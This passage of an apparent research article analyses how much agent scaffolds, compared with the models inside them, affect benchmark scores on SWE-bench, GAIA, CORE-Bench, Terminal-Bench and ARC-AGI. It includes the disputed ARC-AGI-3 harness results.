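Five pairings had more than one entry, which gives some idea of the noise. The median gap between entries for the same pairing was 5.4 points. The largest gap was among three entries that used the epam-ai-run scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 problems. The scaffold may have improved between entries, but the model may have changed too. Anthropic used the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both a June 2024 model and a new version released that October, and Liu and colleagues had to clean up inconsistent model names by hand. The lowest Claude 3.5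 Sonnet score in their data, 168 problems, matches a SWE-agent result that Guo and colleagues date to 20 June 2024, before the newer version existed. Some of the 29.8-point gap is therefore probably a difference between two models.

The leaderboard also shows that a scaffold's advantage depends on the model inside it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, epam-ai-run solved 95 more problems than SWE-agent, but with Claude Sonnet 4 the lead was 51. Epam-ai-run and another scaffold, Agentless, ranked in one order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the opposite order with GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues tested nine such comparisons, and in six the difference was larger than chance would explain, after allowing for the number of tests. Subtracting a fixed bonus for each scaffold therefore cannot correct a leaderboard.

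### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

An experimenter can avoid the gaps in a leaderboard by running every model in every scaffold. Starace did this with GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data. The three scaffolds were:

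- ReAct, in the standard version supplied with a public testing framework
- planner, actor and rater: the planner breaks up the task, the actor works on it with tools, and the rater accepts the answer or asks for more work
- planner and executor: the planner writes a plan without using any tools, and the executor starts afresh and carries it out

The same model played every role within a run. Each of the five models made three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) in each scaffold. These are the Level 2 results, in percent:

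| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Planner, executor | Gap | Gap with API errors counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

The last column is there because an error in the connection to Anthropic's service ended 314 runs, all of them in the two planning scaffolds. The gap for Opus is 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers and 28 if they are left out. Neither treatment is clearly right. The error occurred when the scaffold had trimmed earlier web addresses from the context, so it probably affected longer runs, and possibly harder questions.

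The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor, so the gaps may have little to do with planning. Only the two planning scaffolds had the same tools. Between them, Opus's score differed by 1 point and Sonnet's by 4, while Gemini's differed by 11 and Haiku's by 26, in opposite directions.

ReAct made the most tool calls on Level 2, averaging 22 per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 in the planning scaffolds. A browser may need more calls than a search tool to find the same page. In attempts where a tool call failed, the model still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with a rater and 51% with an executor. Starace suggests that a rater can catch an error and that a written plan can survive a failed step, but did not test either explanation.

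### Dividing up the variance

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* gives the smallest estimate of the scaffold's share. The researchers used an evaluation framework called Corral to test three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) in two scaffolds on eight kinds of scientific work, from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. They used separate sets of questions to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each field, then fitted a statistical model to predict success on the agent tasks. Of the variance this statistical model explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the kind and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

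But the two scaffolds were almost the same. In one, the AI wrote its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text, and in the other, it made tool calls in a structured format. The tools and the rest of the setup were identical. The AI models, however, dated from 2024 to late 2025. A factor's share of variance depends on how much that factor varied, so 1.5% is an estimate of how much the format of tool calls matters and shouldn't be applied to scaffolds in general.

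Another experiment in the same study is better evidence that scaffolds have limits. Before some runs, the researchers put the opening steps of an earlier successful run into the context. On routine workflows, one or two steps were enough to beat the normal score. On tasks where the AI had to form and test hypotheses, only a nearly complete solution helped. The researchers conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the AI's reasoning, though neither of their scaffolds was designed to make the AI test its hypotheses.

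Other studies with more models also find that the model matters much more than the scaffold. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents organise scattered information into a hierarchy, reports average scaffold effects between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while the averages for its nine models span 27.2 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) pools several benchmarks and finds that the range of model effects is 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. Both papers report average effects, which can be zero for a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another.

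CORE-Bench has an extreme example. Nadgir and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent and also in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold:

| | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 68.0% |
| Average | 75.7% | 83.4% | 79.5% |

On average, the scaffolds differ by 8 points and the models by 23. But switching from CORE-Agent to OpenCode lowers Opus's score by 18 points and raises GPT-5.4's by 33. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the scaffold depends on the model. The model accounts for 43% of the variance in these four scores, the scaffold for 5%, and the interaction for just over half.

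How much of this "comes from the scaffold" depends on who gets the interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which splits scores on medical tasks in the same way and also separates out the variation between repeated runs, defines the scaffold's share to include the interaction. By that definition the scaffold's share here is 57%. Someone who counted only the average effect would report 5% from the same four numbers, and someone who gave the interaction to the model would credit the model with 95%. (The four scores are only an illustration. Each rests on 39 tasks, and GPT-5.4 used medium reasoning effort in CORE-Agent and high in OpenCode.)

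A model can also get the same total score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of these differences would also appear between two runs in the same scaffold. Still, for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved in at least one scaffold, so choosing the right scaffold for each task in advance would have produced a score of 100%.

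Agents also failed in different ways depending on the scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures. In 18 of them the agent computed the wrong quantity, and 14 of those were with CORE-Agent. All six cases where the agent couldn't install the software a paper needed were with OpenCode. Agents that found the cause of a crash and fixed it directly succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the paper's code from scratch. Agents used direct fixes in 82% of cases with Codex CLI and 49% with CORE-Agent. The scaffold seems to influence which strategy the model uses, and the model determines how well that strategy works.

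### Why the studies disagree

Scaffold effects vary partly because the tasks differ. In much software work, an agent can do nearly everything through a command line, so a plain loop is enough. GAIA requires finding things on the web, so the choice of browser or search tool matters more. Scaffold effects were also very large on some ARC-AGI-3 games, where the record of past moves soon fills the context.

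The same type of scaffold can do well on one set of tasks and badly on another. ReAct matched Claude Code in METR's test with Opus 4.5. But in the customer-service test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ReAct scored lowest of the four scaffolds with all three models. Switching GPT-4o from structured tool calls to ReAct lowered its score from 66.7% to 40.0%, a loss of four tasks out of 15.

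Some of the measured gaps between scaffolds come from faults that a competent engineer could fix quickly. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on SWE-bench often saved their changes in a way that left an empty file for the grader. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. METR looked for technical faults before comparing its scaffolds, whereas leaderboard entries are submitted with whatever faults they have. A forecaster who wants to know what the best systems can do should assume that somebody will fix such faults. Studies that include badly made scaffolds will overstate how much someone with a decent scaffold can gain by improving it.

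A developer may also train a model to work in the developer's own scaffold. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 84.6% in OpenCode, a difference of five tasks. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Guo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest in Anthropic's Claude Code and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest in Google's Gemini CLI. *Finding the Right Fit* points out that developers design these scaffolds first for their own products, so the scaffolds may not suit every kind of work.

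Those products need to work well with a person, which most benchmarks don't test. METR notes that people who use Claude Code and Codex often check on the agent as it works, while METR's time-horizon tasks involve no human. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by reporting to a user who didn't exist and offering to do more if asked, which would be sensible in normal use.

In a study by Nadgir and colleagues, five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. Working alone took about 2.1 times as long. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent needed no help beyond the initial setup. In the other six, someone stepped in with anything from a small suggestion to a complete change of direction. A scaffold that makes such corrections easy could be very useful to its users without raising scores on an autonomous test. The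 study tested no other scaffold, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from Codex CLI.

### Whether the effect shrinks as models improve

Better models appear to gain less from scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. In the results Guo and colleagues collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across six public scaffolds, a gap of 20 points, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%, a gap of 4.4 points.

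The second range mixes two models, since the 73.2% is from Opus 4 and the higher scores are from Opus 4.5, so the table below separates them. The range is also closer to the ceiling, so the table gives the gaps in log-odds as well as in percentage points. It includes newer models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for comparison.

| Test and model | Lowest | Highest | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
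| **SWE-bench Verified** | | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the June 2024 run | 49.0% | 53.6% | 4.6 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.0** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 33.9% | 49.6% | 15.7 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | 78.4% | 13.7 | 0.68 |
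| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 76.4% | 18.4 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 80.2% | 20.8 | 1.02 |

The ceiling explains only a small part of the gap's fall on SWE-bench Verified, because the gap still falls from 0.83 to 0.24 when measured in log-odds. If faulty problems lower the real ceiling to 83.6%, the lowest figure considered earlier, the gap in log-odds falls less, from 0.98 to 0.61.

A bigger problem is the score of 33.6%, from the June 2024 run with the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without it, the remaining five scaffolds differ by only 4.6 points, about as much as the scaffolds for Opus 4 and 4.5. That doesn't prove the effect stayed the same, because the five don't include every scaffold. Liu and colleagues list a score of 63.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost 10 points above the best of the six. In their data, scores for the later Claude Sonnet 4 still differ by up to 19.8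 points across eight scaffolds. The Opus comparison is also limited because each model has only two scores, and if Opus 4.5 uses medium reasoning in the lower-scoring scaffold, its gap grows from 0.8 to 3.2 points.

*Beyond the Model* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by running successive models in the same two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with Qwen3.7-Max. The pattern was less regular for DeepSeek's models. OpenCode added little for the early R1, more for V3 and V3.1, and almost nothing for V4-Pro, which scored 34.3 in OpenCode and 33.7 in mini-SWE-agent. Those scores are too far below the maximum for a ceiling effect to explain the small gap. The R1 result also suggests that a model has to reach a certain level before it can use an elaborate scaffold.

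In *InfoOrgBench*, scores for seven of the nine models differed by at most 2.3 points between scaffolds. The exceptions were MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, at 3.4 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 5.3. Both were the weakest models on one of the benchmark's three task families, which fits the idea that weaker models depend more on the scaffold.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, by contrast, the newer models in the table have gaps at least as large as GPT-5's in log-odds. Across the 20 models that Guo and colleagues could compare in three or more scaffolds, the median gap was 13.6 points. These are public entries rather than a controlled experiment, and the gap between best and worst tends to widen as more teams submit scaffolds for a model. The leading scaffolds can also use far more computation. With Claude Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness scored 76.4% with a median of 755,000 input tokens per attempt, while Terminus 2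 scored 62.9% with 79,000. Even so, nothing in these results suggests that the scaffold's effect is disappearing on command-line work.

In a preregistered test, Starace predicted that the three leading models on GAIA (Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) would have smaller scaffold gaps than Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The test used a logistic regression to model the log-odds of a correct answer from the scaffold, model, difficulty level and question. A second version added a term for each combination of scaffold and model. These terms improved the fit far more than expected by chance if every scaffold helped all the models equally (p < 0.0001), whether or not the API errors counted as wrong answers.

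The effects differed between models, but not in the predicted direction. With API errors excluded, the planning scaffolds raised Opus's log-odds of a correct answer by 1.20 and 1.29 compared with ReAct, more than for most of the other models, so Starace rejected the prediction. On the easier questions, the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on the harder ones it was 26, 22 and 28. The data don't show which of Starace's two explanations is right: a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the task is hard, or the strong models may have scored too close to the maximum on the easy questions for their gaps to show.

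The rejection depends heavily on Opus and on how the API errors are treated. When the errors count as wrong answers, Opus's gains fall to 0.40 and 0.08. Even with the errors left out, the average gap on the harder questions is 17 points for the three leading models and 24 for the other two, which is the direction Starace predicted. Between the two planning scaffolds, which had the same tools, the difference is 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Nobody planned that comparison in advance, and Haiku did especially badly with one of the two scaffolds, so it casts doubt on the rejection but doesn't prove that the effect shrinks.

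Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money. A model that can't reason at length before acting may gain more from a separate planning step than it would with reasoning on, so these gaps could overstate what a scaffold adds to a reasoning model.

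## ARC-AGI: the same models scored alone and inside systems

Most of these experiments compare scaffolds at a single date, so they can't show how long an advantage lasts before new models catch up. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are better for measuring this, because the ARC Prize Foundation has published scores for bare models and custom systems on the same puzzles since 2024.

François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, made the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. In the format described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each task gives usually about three example pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. Every task has its own rule, so the test-taker cannot look it up. Two people who tried the original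 private tasks scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but has harder rules.

### Refinement loops

In mid-2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a system around OpenAI's GPT-4o that scored 43% on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o alone scored 5%, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. Both scores are for the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but sends to AI companies' servers when it tests their models.

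Greenblatt's system scored 42% on the public tasks, almost the same as on the semi-private ones. The close match matters because public scores can be misleading. Icecuber, which won a 2020 contest on these puzzles, scored 39% on the public tasks but only 17% on the semi-private ones.

Greenblatt's system had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each puzzle, revise them, and submit the most promising. Chollet and colleagues call this kind of method a refinement loop, and a typical one works like this:

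1. The scaffold shows the model the example pairs and asks for programs that turn each first grid into its second.
2. It runs every program on the examples and compares the output with the known answers.
3. It returns the better programs to the model, along with their mistakes, and asks for improved versions.
4. When a program gets every example right, or the budget runs out, the scaffold runs the best program on the new grid and submits the result.

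The loop works because the examples come with answers, so the scaffold can check a program without knowing the solution to the test. Software often comes with tests that allow the same kind of check, but a legal opinion doesn't. The check is imperfect even on these puzzles, because a program can fit three examples and still implement the wrong rule.

Two systems from 2025 changed what the loop refines. Berman's wrote its candidate rules in English, while Pang's wrote them in Python and built up a library of reusable functions. Late that year the company Poetiq ran a refinement loop on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize (2025) verified that the loop raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task, compared with 37.6% at $2.20 for Opus 4.5 alone. The method therefore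 worked with both models, but it cost 38 times as much as the model alone for Gemini and about 27 times as much for Opus.

Some refinement loops don't use a general-purpose model. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and improves its own answer in up to 16 steps. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It trains a new network on each puzzle in about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and it scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1. A chart of the best systems would have to include such programs if they ever scored highest, although their scores don't show whether AI can do other work.

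### How long the systems stayed ahead

The four comparisons in the table give some idea of how quickly models caught up with these systems. The later date in each is when a model without a custom scaffold had passed the system's score.

| Benchmark | Custom system | Date | Model without a custom scaffold | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Greenblatt with GPT-4o, 43% | mid-2024 | o3-preview, 75% | December 2024 | about 6 months |
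| ARC-AGI-2 | Berman's and Pang's systems | after March 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 31% | November 2025 | under 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro, 54% | December 2025 | Claude Fable 5, 89.2% | by June 2026 | at most 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Johan Land's system, 72.9% | February 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 89.2% | by June 2026 | at most 4 months |

The last three lags are upper limits. Berman's and Pang's systems can't have scored on ARC-AGI-2 before the benchmark existed. Claude Fable 5 beat Poetiq's score by 35 points and Land's by 16, so an earlier model had probably passed both.

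Four cases are too few to estimate a typical lag, especially since they cover two similar sets of puzzles and one model appears twice. The best model now scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so models were also bound to overtake every system eventually. Still, in these four cases the gains lasted months rather than years.

The first case depends on ignoring the price. OpenAI's o3-preview scored 75% at $200 per task and 88% at more than $1,000, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025). About eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75%, at $0.49 per task, roughly a four-hundredth of the cost.

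Developers kept building custom systems after a new model came out, because they could build the next one on top of it. Poetiq's verified result came less than three weeks after the addendum reported Gemini 3 Pro's scores. Its gain was 0.96 in log-odds, smaller than the 2.66 Greenblatt got with GPT-4o. The two used different puzzles and loops, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that better models gain less.

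One plausible reason is that reasoning models already do some of the loop's work before they answer. Chollet and colleagues quote a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 identifies a puzzle constraint that its current solution may break, then proposes trying other arrangements. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, used 138,000 tokens on a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96.

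In December 2025 the foundation predicted that general-purpose refinement would move "behind the API" of commercial systems. The API is the interface through which other companies' software calls a model, and the developer can run anything behind it. The developer can therefore make a scaffold's function part of what customers call "the model" either by training it into the weights or by running it as ordinary software on its own servers. The next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, led to a public dispute about whether the second method should count.

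### A record, and a reply from OpenAI

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games and heavily penalises wasted moves. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, and an AI that takes twice as many scores only 25% on that level. A scaffold that reduces wasted moves can therefore raise a model's score substantially.

Anyone can play the 25 public games, but the official scores come from 55 semi-private ones. It is unclear which set is harder. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the public games as harder and predicts higher scores on the semi-private ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol, run in the official scaffold both times, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Scores from the two sets should therefore be listed in separate columns.

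| Date in 2026 | Model | Scaffold | Public games | Semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | | 30.2% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with two settings changed | 38.3% | |
| 21 August | Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's AVO | 100% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | | 62.7% |
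| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | | 99.9% |

In the foundation's minimal official scaffold, scores rose slowly at first. Claude Opus 4.8 set a record with 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol later raised it to 7.8%. Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, nearly four times the previous best.

Five days later, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff were puzzled that a model able to finish Pokémon FireRed did so badly at simple puzzle games. They read the model's attempts and found that the official scaffold was causing it to lose earlier information in two ways.

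The first concerns the model's reasoning, which the official scaffold discarded after each move. A reasoning model writes private reasoning, then a visible reply, which here is a move and perhaps a short note. The scaffold kept only the reply. Suppose the model presses a blue switch, sees a wall move, and works out that it should press the switch twice more and walk through the gap. If its visible reply is only "press blue", the next call contains the grids and a record of the press, but not the plan. The model has to work out the plan again, which uses more tokens. It may also reach a different conclusion and abandon a good plan halfway, or repeat an experiment, and every wasted move lowers the score.

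Second, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages from the record of the game when the text in the context passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 64 by 64 cells, or 4,096, so at one character per cell the context holds at most 42 grids. A game can last hundreds of moves, and the first grids deleted are from the opening, when a player tries each control to see what it does.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from call to call. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation when it gets too long, instead of deleting the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

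The drop in token use supports OpenAI's explanation, since a model that retains its conclusions doesn't need to derive them again. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and these figures don't separate the effects of the two settings. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning in the context, so discarding it puts them in conditions unlike their training. A model trained differently might lose less.

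The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's new score of 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. These scores aren't comparable, because the first is for the public games and the second is for the semi-private ones. The official ranking may also have been unfair. The Decoder reports a disagreement over whether the foundation had called OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features the Claude interface already had. If it did, the two models were tested under different conditions, even though the scaffold was nominally the same.

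### Chollet's line, and two systems that test it

In reply, Chollet ruled out any scaffold "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted settings that every customer could use and that the developer had not made for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue", since developers offer different settings, but thought it acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost clearly.

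Retained reasoning and compaction are clearly on the permitted side of that line. AVO, an agent from the chip company NVIDIA, is harder to place. NVIDIA (2026) built it to write faster versions of the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. In that work, it explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions. Its main agent reads the existing code, plans a change, makes it and tests it, and its memory persists throughout. A supervisor watches the whole search and can step in when progress stalls.

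For ARC-AGI-3, the team kept the agent and changed the tools and the evaluation method. Using Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%. The architecture was not built specifically for the benchmark, but the tools connecting it to the games presumably contain knowledge of the format, which Chollet's rule forbids.

NVIDIA describes the result as a rise from a 30% baseline to 100%. Again, the baseline is for the semi-private games and the new score is for the public ones, so the 70-point difference doesn't measure the scaffold's contribution. Anyone adapting an agent can also practise on the public games. AVO's result shows that a system containing Opus 5 can finish these games efficiently, but it is weaker evidence of how the system would do on games its engineers had never seen.

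Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade*, from a company that sells software for building agents, lists even larger differences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% on the public games in a "cold" run, without notes from earlier attempts. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 88.78% when it started with notes that GPT-5.6 had written. These are a vendor's own results, so they deserve little weight. Gemini's score does illustrate how a result can stop measuring a model's own ability, because notes about a particular game can give the model much of a solution it might not have found itself.

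### Two official scores for one model

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the two scaffolds the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every developer's models, and the model itself has to write down whatever it wants to remember. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. The foundation ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

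| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost, rounded | Provider Adapter cost, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

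Reasoning effort hardly affects scores in the Provider Adapter harness, where all six are within about 3 points of each other. In the Standard harness they range over 45 points. The Provider Adapter harness also scored higher for less money, as the Standard runs cost between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much at the same effort. Poetiq's gain, by contrast, had cost 38 times as much per task. A better scaffold can raise a score by using more computation or by wasting less, so a forecaster who assumes that every scaffold gain is expensive would be wrong about the Provider Adapter harness.

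Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off has to think in its visible reply, which the scaffold keeps. A low reasoning setting may then be the worst choice, because it moves the thinking into private reasoning, which the scaffold discards. This explanation is a guess, since the foundation doesn't offer it and each figure comes from a single run.

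Many press reports set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, admitting that its own coverage had done the same. Sol's score came from the official minimal scaffold and Astra's from the Provider Adapter harness. Because the foundation ran Astra in both, the difference can be split with the formula from the case for measuring by model:

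99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

About 60% of the apparent jump comes from replacing the model and 40% from replacing the scaffold. The split might differ if the scaffold were replaced first, but checking this would require a semi-private score for Sol in the Provider Adapter harness. On the public games, similar settings had raised Sol's score by 25 points.

The reported score also depends slightly on which run is chosen. OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, the Provider Adapter result at maximum effort, while the published version gave 99.99%.

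The foundation now plans to report both conditions and label them. Its testing policy still bars it from using undeclared extra tools, such as code execution or web search. The policy also limits any semi-private run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than that, and the most expensive cost nearly five times the limit. The computing budget is part of the system, so waiving the limit for some models adds another difference in how the scores were produced.

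### Whether any scaffold is neutral

The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same interface, but it doesn't affect them all equally. Discarding private reasoning is a bigger handicap for a model that does most of its thinking there than for one that writes good visible notes. The score therefore measures note-taking as well as the ability to learn a game. Astra was good at both. It invented a compact notation for its notes, in which a phrase such as "retract10 to2" records one step of a plan.

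The foundation replies that a future general AI should be able to manage under these conditions, and that only a shared interface allows developers to be compared directly. That demand is reasonable for a general intelligence, but it is less relevant to someone using ChatGPT or Codex, where OpenAI keeps the reasoning by default.

The foundation also says it tries to give people and AI the same test. The Standard harness is an odd choice for that aim because it discards a model's reasoning after each move. The human players had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember their earlier thoughts. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to their situation, although people don't get software that summarises the game so far.

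The Provider Adapter harness has the opposite weakness. Each developer supplies its own features, so comparing two developers means comparing two systems. Chollet's rule excludes features made for the benchmark, but a company could improve its summaries for long games in general with this benchmark in mind, and outsiders couldn't tell.

The minimal scaffold has also changed. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation revised the default prompt around the time of Opus 4.8's record to explicitly invite the model to carry notes forward. The change may be a sensible correction, but it could account for some of the rise from 0.50% in March to 62.7% in September. Measuring how much would require rerunning an early model under the new prompt.

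No scaffold can be neutral between models whose developers trained them to work in different ways. Publishing a model's scores both alone and inside its developer's system is better than choosing one, because the difference shows how much the model depends on that developer's software. A trend line should still use scores from only one of these conditions.

### Training for the format

A model's score can also rise because its developer trained it on similar games. Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain. The Decoder suggests that even without the exact games, annotators could have labelled useful moves and recoveries from mistakes in similar puzzles, and reinforcement learning could have rewarded exploration and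 planning.

Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, can be used to check the ARC-AGI-3 results. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. On ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's Fable-class models had scored around 20%, well behind Opus 5's 30.2%. Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 by far less on Witness than the jump from 1.5% to 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 would suggest.

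Two games provide similar evidence. In one with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined rules in an unusual way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on data from the same genre.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, disagrees that the results rule out a broader improvement. He argues that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game may be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones.

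Witness is one person's benchmark, and its results can't show what data Anthropic used, but they are a good reason not to treat the whole jump on ARC-AGI-3 as an improvement in general reasoning. They also make it harder to tell whether scaffold gains pass into models. When a model overtakes a custom system, the model's developer may have trained it to do what the scaffold did, or trained it on that type of puzzle. The scores look the same in both cases, but only the first kind of training would be likely to help with other work.

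Astra's behaviour gives some support to the first explanation. Rodionov's agent modelled each game in code because a person had designed it that way. Astra wrote its own programs for reading the board, modelling the game and searching for a route when it could run code in a more elaborate scaffold called PRO-LONG. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program for navigation, then others for combat and for moving patrols. PRO-LONG's designers may have encouraged this, so Astra's behaviour in the Standard harness is clearer evidence. There it also kept a compact model of the rules, although it could only record the model in its notes.

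### Scores since October 2026

By 20 November 2026 the top of the benchmark had become crowded. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores, with the older ARC-AGI-2 for comparison:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 91.3% | 97.46% |
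| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |

The table has one ARC-AGI-3 column and doesn't label the scaffold, despite the policy. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which is close to the Provider Adapter result and far from the Standard one, so the other scores near 100% probably come from developers' own context features too. The two models at the bottom score about 80% on ARC-AGI-2 and almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. The scaffold could explain part of that difference, but without labels, readers can't tell.

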